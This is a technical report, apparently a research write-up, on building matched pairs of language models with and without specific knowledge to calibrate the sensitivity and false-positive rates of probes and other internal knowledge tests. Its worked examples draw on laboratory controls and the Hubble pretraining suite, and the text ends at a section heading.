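# Matched pairs of language models, with and without specific knowledge, for calibrating tests of what a model knows

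## What a matched pair is and what it is meant to calibrate

A matched pair is two language models built to be as alike as possible, except that one is trained on a specific body of knowledge and the other is not. Because researchers know which model was given the knowledge, they can use the pair to calibrate tests that use a model's internals to detect knowledge.

Matched pairs are most clearly needed when a test finds nothing. Suppose an auditor tests whether a model has learned the recipe for a certain toxin by running a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal numbers rather than its answers, and the probe finds nothing. The model may not know the recipe, or the probe may be too weak to detect it. To interpret the result, the auditor needs to know the probe's sensitivity, which is the share of cases with the knowledge present that it flags, and its false-positive rate,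 which is the share of cases with the knowledge absent that it flags. An empty result is very weak evidence of absence if the probe misses seven of every ten facts the model knows, but good evidence if it misses only one in a hundred.

Few published probes come with these figures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, therefore lists "not encoded, because probe accuracy was low" among the inferences that probing does not support. According to *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a failed probe shows only that a linear classifier could not recover the property at the place where the researcher looked. That is sound advice, but it leaves an auditor with no way to report that something is absent. A matched pair makes such a report possible, because its builders know what went into each model and can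 count the test's mistakes.

### What the tests measure

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of dozens of layers. At each token position, the model holds a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer computes something from these lists and adds its output to them. The running list is called the residual stream. Each activation therefore belongs to a particular input, layer and token position.

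A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a yes-or-no score. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples. *LUMOS* (2026), for instance, presents each question once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. It fits a separate classifier at every layer to tell the two apart from the activation at the last token, and keeps the layer that does best on a development set.

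A probe can also score well by learning the task during fitting, with little help from the model. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed fitting the same probe to random labels, which only the probe can learn, and subtracting that accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference, called selectivity, guards against crediting the model with what the probe learned, but it does not estimate how often the probe misses knowledge the model has.

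An activation difference is one model's activation minus the other's on the same input, at the same layer and position. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) defines it for a model before and after further training:

δ(layer, position) = h_finetuned(layer, position) − h_base(layer, position)

where h is the activation. The subtraction makes sense only if the two models use their internal coordinates in the same way, which holds roughly for a model and its own finetuned copy and generally fails for two models trained separately from scratch.

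A crosscoder avoids that restriction. It learns a single dictionary of features from the activations of both models, with only a few features active at a time, and each feature has its own direction in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, call a feature exclusive to one model if it contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the other model's activations. In standard crosscoders, researchers accept features that come close to this. Such a feature is only a candidate for knowledge that one model has and the other lacks, because training can rotate the direction of an old feature and, as Barez and colleagues point out, dictionary methods cannot currently tell a rotated feature from a new one.

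### Positive and negative controls

Analytical laboratories have long had to allow for instruments that may fail to detect a substance that is present. A laboratory that tests river water for lead, for example, adds a known mass of lead to one portion of water and puts it through the whole procedure. It also runs the procedure on a portion that should contain no lead. The Massachusetts state government's *Glossary Quality Assurance Terminology* calls the first a matrix spike (the matrix is the material that contains the substance of interest) and the second a method blank. It requires the blank to resemble the sample's matrix as closely as possible and to go through exactly the same analysis.

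In a matched pair, the exposed model, whose training data contained the target knowledge, is the spiked sample, or positive control. The unexposed model, whose training data was meant to lack that knowledge, is the blank, or negative control. Everything else the two models learned corresponds to the water, and it should be the same in both so that a difference in test results can be attributed to the target knowledge. A network with random weights also lacks the toxin recipe, but it is a poor blank, as distilled water would be for a test on river mud, because it also lacks everything else the exposed model learned.

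A worthless test can pass either control alone. A probe that flags every fact in every model passes on the exposed model, and a probe that never flags anything passes on the unexposed one. *6.7 Test validity, data interpretation and assay limitations* (Mulders, 2021), part of a laboratory manual for measles and rubella, invalidates a run if even one positive control gives a negative result or one negative control gives a positive result. The same protocol tests each patient's specimen for a human gene. If the laboratory finds neither the virus nor the human gene, it reports the specimen as undetermined rather than negative. An auditor could likewise report an empty probe result as undetermined until the probe has found the knowledge in an exposed model.

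Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used both controls on language models, though for a different question. He altered the internal computation of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. As the negative control, he ran shams, in which he altered nothing and asked the same question. The models' reports did not separate altered runs from shams. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores above a randomly chosen sham, was about 0.5007, where chance is 0.5. Alone, this result could have meant that the test was too insensitive to detect a difference. But the positive control, a model he had finetuned to report such changes, classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams correctly under the same procedure. The test could therefore detect accurate reports, so the null result is evidence about the models.

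A positive control of that strength shows that a test can detect a strong signal, but gives little evidence that it can detect a weak one. Laboratories therefore state a detection limit, the lowest concentration that the method can distinguish from zero at a stated probability. The US environmental regulator, the EPA, also lists control samples that verify adequate sensitivity at the "levels of concern". For language models, the equivalent of concentration is dose, which is how much target text a model trained on, usually measured by the number of times a passage was repeated. The detection limit is the smallest dose that a test detects at a stated sensitivity and false-positive rate.

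Text added to training data at low doses may leave no trace in the model, whereas lead added to a water sample is certain to be there. Braun ran his probing procedure on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark items, and it detected no contamination at either of the two repetition counts he tried. He leaves open whether the procedure was too weak or whether so few repetitions left no trace for any linear probe to find. An exposed model is a proper positive control only once a separate check, such as direct questions about the planted text, has confirmed that the model learned it.

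### Ways of making a pair

Researchers can plant text, filter it out, or train a model on it and then try to remove what it learned.

Planting can happen during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of general text, or during finetuning, a shorter phase of further training on selected data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted book passages, biographies and test questions during pretraining. They first removed documents that matched these insertions from an English web corpus, then trained "standard" models on that corpus and "perturbed" models on the same corpus with the insertions added. A common method for finetuning is synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers generate many documents that all presuppose a chosen fact, often a false one, and train an existing model on them. The model before that training is the unexposed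 member of the pair. Finetuning takes far less compute than pretraining, but the model learns the planted fact late and over a short, concentrated period, unlike most of what it learns.

Filtering removes naturally occurring knowledge instead of planting invented facts. The exposed model trains on the whole corpus, and the unexposed model trains on a version from which the builders have removed the relevant documents. Barez and colleagues give as a notable example the work of O'Brien and colleagues, who trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of their data and removed knowledge that serves as a proxy for biohazardous capabilities. Filtered pairs, unlike pairs built with planted biographies, differ in knowledge that auditors worry about. But no filter catches every document, so the builders have to show that the unexposed model lacks the knowledge, which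 they can nearly take for granted with an invented fact.

An unlearned model is an exposed model that its builders have altered to suppress or remove the target knowledge. It takes little compute to make and otherwise stays close to the original. It is a doubtful negative control, because a model that no longer produces an answer may still store it. The standard for comparison is a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the target data.

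### Differences that spoil the match

The two models in a matched pair are meant to differ only in whether they have the specific knowledge, but in practice they always differ at least slightly in other ways. If a test responds to one of those other differences, the result can be mistaken for detection of the knowledge.

Random seed and data order are the most general nuisances. The seed fixes a network's starting weights and other chance choices in training, and data order changes the path training takes. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Frankle and colleagues, who restarted training several times from one checkpoint (a saved state of a half-trained model) with different random noise. Runs that split early could end in solutions separated by a barrier of higher error, while runs that split late tended not to. A pair that shares most of its training is therefore better matched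 in this respect than a pair trained separately from the start. A mismatch in seed or data order does the most harm to activation differences and to any probe fitted on one model and applied to the other.

Filtering shortens the corpus, so the unexposed model either trains on fewer tokens or trains on replacement text, which gives it knowledge that the exposed model lacks. Planting raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Wei and colleagues spliced each inserted text between two existing documents and cut the training sequence back to its original length, which kept the order and content of the training data nearly the same for both models. Their insertions made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus, and they found no loss of general ability in the models trained on them.

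Losing related knowledge is harder to avoid. A filter that removes documents on dangerous viruses also removes much ordinary virology, and unlearning can likewise damage neighbouring knowledge. The two models then differ in what they know about a whole area of the subject, and a test that distinguishes them may be detecting any part of that difference.

Finetuned pairs can also make a test look more sensitive than it is. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that training on a narrow set of documents shifts a model's activations even on unrelated web text, enough to reveal the subject of the finetuning from the first few tokens. A test that picks up this shift has detected the finetuning, and may miss the same fact in a model that learned it from scattered mentions in pretraining.

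A null pair measures how much these nuisances affect a test's results. It consists of two models that are alike in the target knowledge but differ in something like random seed, so any difference in knowledge that the test reports between them is a false positive.

### Stored knowledge, familiarity and the prompt

Even with a well-matched pair, a test can give a positive result for reasons other than stored knowledge, meaning information about the target that training put into the model's weights. For example, each biography in *Hubble* describes an invented person with nine attributes, including a name, a nationality, a birthday and a UUID (a long random identifier). Wei and colleagues chose names to suit the nationalities so that the people would be plausible. A probe for nationality could therefore do better than chance on a model that never trained on the biographies, because the name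 in the test prompt is a clue to the nationality. A probe for the UUID could not use the name this way, because the UUID is random.

The nationality case is one of prompt content, because the information was already in the test input. The usual check is a classifier that sees only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes one that is the same kind of classifier as the probe but uses weighted counts of a prompt's words instead of its activations. Such baselines can be very strong. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for predicting a model's decision before the model had written out any reasoning beat the text-only classifier only modestly. Braun cites a worse case, in which Das and colleagues separated texts that a model had trained on from texts that it had not, without using the model. They could do this because the collections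 came from different dates and could be told apart by topic and style.

Topic familiarity lies between the two. A model trained extensively on virology will process the field's vocabulary differently from one that was not, whether or not either contains knowledge of a particular protocol. A probe meant to detect knowledge of the protocol may detect only this familiarity. A text-only classifier cannot reveal the error, because familiarity is a property of the model, not the prompt.

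Running the same prompts through both models in a pair controls for prompt content fairly well, because a probe that succeeds equally on the unexposed model has not detected anything specific to the target knowledge. It controls for familiarity only if both models learned the surrounding subject, which is a reasonable assumption for a planted biography but a poor one for a pair made by filtering out a whole field. Researchers who control the training data can add a comparison within the exposed model. They divide one pool of items at random, train on one half, withhold the other, and test on both. Topic, style and difficulty then differ between the halves only by chance, and Braun regards this as the only exact way to make the two sets comparable. *Hubble* allows this comparison because its random assignment includes items with zero copies.

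## How pairs yield estimates of sensitivity and false positives

When a probe scores slightly higher on the exposed model than on the unexposed one, either the target knowledge or the random seed may have caused the difference. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how much the difference varies across pairs that use the same target knowledge but different seeds.

### The variance of a paired difference

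Imagine a laboratory that builds the same matched pair many times, each time with a fresh seed and a fresh sample of the corpus. In any one pair, the scores of the exposed model (E) and the unexposed model (U) are

S_E = B + N_E + k

S_U = B + N_U

B is the variation that the two models share, for instance because both trained on a sample rich in toxicology. N_E and N_U are the nuisance variation specific to each model. The knowledge effect, k, is the amount by which the target knowledge raises the score. If B, N_E and N_U are independent, with variance τ² for B and ν² for each N, then a single score has variance σ² = τ² + ν². The correlation between the two scores is ρ = τ²/σ², the fraction of the variance that they share.

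Subtraction cancels B:

D = S_E − S_U = k + N_E − N_U

Var(D) = 2ν² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The average of D is k whatever the value of ρ. Good matching leaves the size of the effect unchanged and reduces the noise around it.

In an invented example, σ = 1, k = 1 and the scores follow a normal distribution. To get a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the researcher sets the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations of D, which a normal variable centred on zero exceeds 5 percent of the time. With ρ = 0.9, D has a variance of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.447, so the threshold is 0.736. For pairs with the knowledge, D is centred on 1 and exceeds the threshold about 72 percent of the time. If the researcher compares two unrelated models instead, ρ is 0, the threshold rises to 2.326 and the sensitivity drops to 17 percent.

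| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of D | 5% threshold | Sensitivity when k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.33 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.04 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 94% |

A researcher who already knows the average score of unexposed models could compare the exposed model with that average instead of with its twin. The variance of that difference would be σ², the same as the variance of D when the correlation ρ is 0.5. At lower correlations, subtracting the twin's score adds more noise than it removes.

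*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) tested the idea in an economic simulation by running competing policies on the same random seeds. Reusing seeds reduced the variance of the comparison when outcomes were positively correlated, but did not help when the correlation was weak or absent. The paper does not settle whether training pipelines behave the same way.

### What raises the correlation and what destroys it

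In principle, two models share more variation if they start from the same initial weights and train on the same documents in the same order. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order seems to increase shared variation little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions and measured the standard deviation of the final loss (the model's prediction error). The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. If the loss were the test score, ρ would be about 0.14 for two models that share only data order and 0.23 for two that share only initial weights. Five runs per condition are too few to distinguish either value from zero.

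Pretraining both models in a pair from the same seed may not be enough to match them closely. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models pretrained from the same seed correlated only slightly more than models from different seeds, because graphics processors do not repeat their arithmetic exactly.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, show that such small causes can matter. They perturbed otherwise identical training runs by tiny amounts and measured how far the resulting networks' weights and activations diverged. In an early "chaotic" phase, even extremely small perturbations reliably made the runs diverge, but the effect faded quickly as training went on.

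The planted text in a matched pair is itself a perturbation, so two models with the same seed and data order begin to diverge at the first inserted passage. If that passage comes early, the models may end up not much more alike than two separate runs. The safest way to get a high ρ is therefore to make both models from one late checkpoint, and a finetuned pair is the extreme case of this.

A researcher doesn't need to estimate ρ separately, since the spread of D over several pairs already reflects it. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used the paired design to test whether a phase of synthetic tasks before ordinary pretraining improves 3-billion-parameter models. It computed the difference between models with and without that phase for each of three seeds. On a measure of verbatim retrieval, prediction error fell by 0.033 on average but rose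 by 0.014 in one seed, so a researcher who had built only that pair would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

### Limits of blank and of detection

Analytical chemists have a standard way to handle an instrument that gives a reading even when the substance is absent. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, set out the two limits that matter here. The limit of blank (LoB) is the highest apparent concentration to expect from repeated measurements of a sample that contains none of the substance:

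LoB = mean of blanks + 1.645 × standard deviation of blanks

If the readings follow a normal distribution, 95 percent of blanks fall below this value and the other 5 percent are false positives. The limit of detection (LoD) is the lowest concentration that the laboratory can reliably distinguish from the limit of blank:

LoD = LoB + 1.645 × standard deviation of low-concentration samples

At that concentration, 95 percent of samples exceed the limit of blank and the laboratory misses 5 percent.

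An older shortcut measures only blanks, which contain none of the substance, and sets the detection limit at their mean reading plus two or more standard deviations. Armbruster and Pry object that this gives no evidence that a small amount of the substance produces a signal distinguishable from a blank's. They quote an earlier criticism that the shortcut "defines only the ability to measure nothing." Similarly, running a probe only on unexposed models gives no evidence that it would detect the knowledge in an exposed one.

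For language models, the blanks are null pairs and the reading is D. In the invented example with ρ = 0.9, the limit of blank is 0.736. If D varies as much in pairs with the knowledge as in pairs without it, the limit of detection is twice that, or 1.47. The knowledge effect of 1 lies between the two limits, so the test detected it 72 percent of the time rather than 95 percent. For unrelated models, the limit of detection would be 4.65.

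These figures are in units of the test score, but an auditor wants to know the dose, which for planted text is the number of copies. *Standard Operating Procedure to Optimize Resazurin-Based Viability Assays* addresses the same problem in a laboratory test that measures living cells by fluorescence. The laboratory first finds the limit of blank as a level of fluorescence, then converts it to a concentration with a calibration curve drawn from samples with known numbers of cells. The equivalent curve for planted text relates the number of copies to the score, and its points come from passages planted at random doses, as in *Hubble*.

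Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one copy of a passage raises the average D to 0.4 and every fourfold increase in copies adds another 0.4. The average is then 1.2 at 16 copies and 1.6 at 64, and it reaches the detection limit of 1.47 at about 41 copies. With unrelated models, the detection limit is 4.65, and even 256 copies would raise the average only to 2.0.

A limit established this way holds for the model size, corpus and kind of text on which the researcher measured it. Chemists address a similar problem by having manufacturers establish the limits on at least two instruments and two batches of reagent. For a probe, the equivalent would be to use several training runs and several separate fits. Scores are often not normally distributed, in which case the researcher can replace the formula for the limit of blank with the value that 95 percent of null pairs fall below.

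### Many facts are not many training runs

A researcher with one pair and 1,000 planted facts appears to have plenty of data. But the seed, the data order and any accident of training can affect all 1,000 scores together. For fact j in pair i, the difference between the two models is

D_ij = k + a_i + e_ij

where a_i is a shift that affects every fact in the pair, with variance A², and e_ij is variation particular to the fact, with variance E². The average over m facts has variance A² + E²/m. Testing more facts shrinks the second term and leaves the first as it was.

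Suppose E is 1 and A is 0.3. A researcher who treats 1,000 facts as independent calculates a standard deviation of 0.032 for the average and sets the 5 percent threshold at 0.052. The real standard deviation is 0.302, so about 43 percent of null pairs exceed the threshold. A researcher with only one pair cannot detect this error, because the pair yields a single value of k + a_i, from which k and a_i cannot be separated.

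A single pair yields a false-positive rate for facts, which is the share of absent facts that the probe flags in that pair's unexposed model. The model-level false-positive rate is the share of unexposed models that test positive for the knowledge, counting each training run once. An auditor who applies a test calibrated on these pairs to another model needs the model-level rate.

Variation between training runs can exceed the sampling variation that error bars usually describe, which comes from having a limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a finetuning recipe with only the seed changed, as a control for its comparisons between recipes. The variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance.

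### Difference-in-differences

The shift a_i affects facts that have nothing to do with the target, so a researcher can measure it on those facts and subtract it. This is the difference-in-differences design, which comes from econometrics. It needs two models and two groups of facts, the target facts and a group that the builders left untouched in both models:

(E on target − U on target) − (E on untouched − U on untouched)

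Suppose the exposed model averages 0.70 on target facts and 0.52 on untouched ones, while the unexposed model averages 0.55 and 0.45. The exposed model scores 0.15 higher on the target facts, but it also scores 0.07 higher on the untouched facts, for which both models had the same data. The estimated effect of the knowledge is the difference, 0.08.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used the design on checkpoints of a single model to estimate how much training on a batch of text had improved the model's predictions of that batch. They measured the improvement on the batch between the checkpoint just before the model trained on it and a later one, then subtracted the improvement on held-out text over the same period. They show that under mild assumptions this estimate varies less than a plain comparison of trained with held-out text at the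 later checkpoint.

Their method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, performance on it would have changed by the same amount, on average, as performance on the held-out text. With two models in place of two checkpoints, the assumption becomes that the models would have differed equally on target and untouched facts if neither had trained on the target text. Random assignment of facts to the two groups makes this true on average. The assumption is much harder to defend for a filtered pair. If the filter removed half of virology along with the target protocol, untouched facts about geology can't be used to estimate how much the lost virology lowered the score. Untouched facts about neighbouring viruses would be better, unless models also learn those from the target documents.

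In the example above, with 1,000 facts in each group, the design would reduce the standard deviation from 0.302 to 0.045 if the shift is the same for both groups. Any part of the shift that affects one group more than the other remains, and estimating its size requires more pairs.

### Counting false alarms in null pairs

To estimate the false-positive rate at the level of models, the researcher runs the complete test on null pairs and counts how often it reports a difference in knowledge. Suppose it never does. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarm in n independent null pairs is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on f with 95 percent confidence:

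f_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

One clean null pair excludes only false-positive rates above 95 percent. Twenty clean pairs lower that bound to 13.9 percent, so a test that passes all 20 could still raise a false alarm in about one unexposed model out of seven. Sixty clean pairs lower the bound to 4.9 percent, and getting it below 1 percent takes 299. Armbruster and Pry also recommend samples of 60 and 20, with 60 replicates for a manufacturer that establishes a limit and 20 for a laboratory that checks the manufacturer's figure.

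Pretraining 60 pairs of models is expensive. The closest existing substitute is a multi-seed suite, a set of models trained by one recipe with different seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Any two runs of the same size form a null pair, because both trained on the same corpus. Ten runs make 45 such pairs, but only five that have no model in common, and five pairs with no false positives leave the bound at 45 percent. MultiBERTs, an earlier suite of 25 final models that van der Wal and colleagues list, would give 12 pairs with no model in common and, if none produced a false positive, a bound of 22 percent.

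These suites are more useful for measuring noise than for bounding rare errors. In *PolyPythias*, overall accuracy was mostly steady across seeds, as were the results of probes for linguistic properties such as parts of speech. Answers to individual questions were much less steady, with agreement between seeds of only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were also outliers, with sudden jumps in loss during training and poor final accuracy. A matched pair that included such a run would show a large difference unrelated to the target text. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches, so the variation across seeds reflects noise between separately trained models. A pair split from a late checkpoint should show less noise.

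When even a few extra runs would take too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much a score fluctuates over the last few checkpoints of one run. Those checkpoints share a seed and most of their training, so this fluctuation is only a proxy for variation between runs and cannot replace null pairs.

A single draw of a control may not be representative. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) checked this for a different kind of control, in which it disabled randomly chosen attention heads (components that move information between token positions) to compare them with heads it had selected deliberately. It repeated the random choice eight more times. On the model OLMo 1B, the results stayed within about one percentage point and the original draw was typical, but on Pythia 1B the effect depended mainly on which heads were drawn.

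### Null pairs that differ in their data

A null pair that differs only in seed lacks the difference in training data that every real pair has. For filtered pairs, builders can imitate that difference by removing a different random sample of documents, equal in size, from each model's corpus, while keeping the target documents in both corpora or out of both. The test should then show no difference in target knowledge. Such a null pair reproduces the effect of removing that much data, but not the effect of losing a whole subject. To imitate that, builders would have to remove an unrelated field of similar size from one model's corpus.

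The closest precedent comes from research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained 256 models on random subsets of a dataset, chosen so that each example had exactly 128 "in" models, which were trained on it, and 128 "out" models, which were not. For each example, they fitted one normal distribution to the rescaled confidence of the "in" models and another to that of the "out" models, then calculated which distribution better explained the confidence of the model under test. In this report's terms, an "in" model and an "out" model are a matched pair for that example, and two "out" models are a null pair with different random slices removed.

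A version of Carlini and colleagues' method that needs less computation uses only "out" models and calculates how rarely such a model would be as confident as the one under test. This amounts to a separate limit of blank for every example, which matters because some examples are easy to predict whether or not a model has trained on them. A simple attack with one loss threshold for all examples was right about 60 percent of the time on a standard image task, yet it detected no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting sensitivity at a stated, low false-positive rate instead of average accuracy. At that rate, their method detected 8.4 percent of members on the same task and 1.4 percent on a set of Wikipedia sentences. These rates are calculated over examples, so even a very low rate is little evidence of how the test would vary over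 many training runs.

The method is still the main benchmark for attacks of this kind, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues scaled it up to more than 4,000 language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on a random half of a fixed pool of web text. Going from one reference model to eight raised the AUROC by 13.3 percent, while going from 128 to 256 raised it by 0.2 percent. Even with 128 reference models, the AUROC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data. For a 44-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues halved the dataset and trained on it twice. A single copy of a text is evidently very little exposure, and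 a test that misses it may still detect knowledge that appeared many times in the training data.

### Baselines for the probe itself

Null pairs vary the model, while control tasks check the probing procedure by fitting the same probe to random labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which introduced control tasks, fitted probes to label words by part of speech. For the control, it gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The two probes look equally good on real-task accuracy alone, but the control scores show that the network could memorise nearly any labelling.

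Accuracy on random labels is an imperfect measure of what a probe can learn by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe built from a prompted language model reached 74.48 percent accuracy on a random-label control, although the paper's other experiments indicated that this probe learned little of the task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone, since a model's representations may make even random labels easy to learn.

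Researchers can also design a control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to success when transplanted into another run. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. As a control, the paper shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and refitted the probes. All 50 original probes beat these controls, with an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. For planted facts, an equivalent control would shuffle the labels "planted" and "not planted" among facts of the same type and length.

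A simple baseline, guessing the same answer every time, revealed a serious error in a pilot on one model with 1.5 billion parameters. The experimenters decoded facts such as a person's native language from the model's activations, and accepted an answer only if other facts in a database supported it. All 55 answers they accepted for native language were correct. They then guessed "French" for every person, without using the activations. The same check accepted 63 of these guesses, of which 88.9 percent were correct. Most of the apparent success came from French being common among the people whose answers passed the check. An informal pilot this small establishes nothing general about language models, but the error is easy to repeat. A matched pair offers some protection against it, because a constant guess scores the same on both models and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the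 other.

### Searching many features

So far the researcher has run one test chosen in advance, but in practice researchers often try every layer, several kinds of probe or thousands of features, and report the best result. If each of F features has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the expected number of false positives is 0.05 × F, or about 1,230 for a dictionary of 24,576 features.

The remedy is to repeat the whole search used in the real comparison on each null pair, including the choice of layer and any tuning, and record only the highest score. The threshold is the value that 95 percent of these highest scores fall below. A common alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5 percent by the number of features. It needs no additional null pairs, but it is stricter than necessary when many features respond to the same thing. It also depends on an accurate false-positive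 rate for each feature far out in the tail of the distribution, where few null pairs supply data.

Searching many features greatly reduces sensitivity. In the invented example with ρ = 0.9, the knowledge effect is 2.24 standard deviations of D, and a single planned test detects it 72 percent of the time. If a researcher instead searches 1,000 independent features and only one shows the effect, the threshold rises from 1.645 to about 3.9 standard deviations, and the chance that this feature exceeds it falls to about 5 percent. Researchers should therefore name the layer and feature beforehand if they can. They can also search on half of the facts and test the feature with the strongest effect on the rest. This guards against luck in the choice of facts, but not against a shift that affects the whole pair, because that shift will be present in both halves.

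The same pilot on the small model also used too few random directions in its first null comparison. The experimenters searched about 396,000 directions in the model's weights for ones associated with programming idioms, and compared the results with 500 random directions. All 13 idioms passed this test easily. The finding disappeared when the experimenters drew as many random directions as real ones, with the real directions scoring between 0.7 and 1.8 times as high as the random ones.

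## Pretraining experiments that insert known text

The Hubble suite is the closest thing to a planted pair at pretraining scale. Wei and colleagues, from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, released it in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. They built it to study how language models memorise their training text, but it is also useful for calibration because the number of copies of each inserted passage is known.

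### The models and the inserted texts

The core of the suite is eight models, which cover every combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), training length (100 billion or 500 billion tokens) and data (standard or perturbed). The smaller corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one. In each of the four matched pairs, the standard model is the unexposed member and the perturbed model is the exposed one. Training one 8-billion-parameter model on the smaller corpus took about 7,600 GPU hours, and the whole project took about 200,000.

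The inserted texts represent three risks of memorisation. For copyright, Wei and colleagues inserted 1,000-character passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books and from recent Wikipedia articles. They also inserted one sentence from each of a set of pairs with the same meaning. For privacy, they inserted biographies of invented people, the opening sentences of European Court of Human Rights cases, and chats between people with random usernames. For test contamination, they inserted items and their answers from benchmarks such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

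They assigned each text at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, but used only 0, 1, 16 and 256 for the smaller datasets. For every text with 256 copies, there are roughly two with 64, five with 16, ten with 4, ten with 1 and 28 with none. Higher copy counts need fewer texts because results vary little once a model has memorised the texts strongly. The insertions total 79.9 million tokens across 818,000 training sequences.

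### How a passage goes in

A pretraining pipeline joins documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cuts the result into sequences, which in Hubble are 2,048 tokens long. Wei and colleagues splice each passage between two documents in one of the standard model's sequences, with a marker on each side, and trim the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the passage. The average insertion is about 98 tokens long and replaces about that much ordinary text. The perturbed model is trained on the rest of the sequence at the same point in training as the standard model.

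Before inserting the texts, they removed documents that already contained them. For a text of up to 40 tokens, they searched the corpus for the whole text. For a longer one, they searched for stretches half its length, starting at each quarter of the text. This removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002 percent of the corpus. For very short texts, mostly test questions, removing every match would have eliminated too many documents, so they instead dropped any text that already appeared in the corpus.

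Manual inspection confirmed that nearly all the removed documents were real matches, but it did not measure how many matches the search missed. For a 200-token passage, the search looks for runs of 100 tokens, so paraphrases and documents that quote only 90 tokens stay in the training data. This hardly matters for an invented person's birthday, but it matters more for a passage from a popular novel, which the standard model may partly know.

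Wei and colleagues call the models "minimal pairs" in their conference abstract. The term is accurate for the data but probably not for the weights. On the smaller corpus, an average of 17 of the 1,024 sequences in each training batch contain an insertion, so the two models begin to diverge at about the first update. Kwok and colleagues found that even tiny perturbations this early in training reliably make runs diverge.

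Wei and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints along with the optimizer states, the running statistics that a training algorithm needs to resume where it stopped. A researcher who needs a more closely matched pair should therefore be able to take a late checkpoint of a standard model and continue training two copies, one with new insertions and one without.

### Side effects of the insertions

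Wei and colleagues checked for any loss of general ability by comparing the 1-billion-parameter pairs on standard benchmarks, giving each model five worked examples before every question. On a set of hard school science questions, both models scored 0.40 when trained on the larger corpus and 0.36 when trained on the smaller one. On an easier set, both larger-corpus models scored 0.72, while the smaller-corpus models scored 0.69 (standard) and 0.67 (perturbed). The largest gaps were on a pronoun test, where the perturbed model scored 4 points higher than the standard model with the larger corpus and 5 points lower with the smaller one. Because these gaps run in opposite directions, they look more like noise than a loss of ability.

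The insertions might also interfere with one another, since a perturbed model trains on all of them together. To check, Wei and colleagues trained three more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, one with only the copyright texts inserted, one with only the privacy texts and one with only the test items. The core perturbed model matched each of them on the corresponding texts. This rules out large interference between domains, but not between texts in the same domain, which did occur in one dataset.

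The dataset is ELLie, a test of whether a model understands sentences with words left out. The standard models scored close to zero on it, while the perturbed models scored above 50 percent, even on items with zero copies. Many ELLie items share a first sentence and differ only in the second. Random assignment had given some of these similar items different numbers of copies, so a model could learn about an item with zero copies from a similar one with 16. Wei and colleagues conclude that ELLie is unusable for studying the effect of the number of copies.

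### More copies, larger corpora and later insertion

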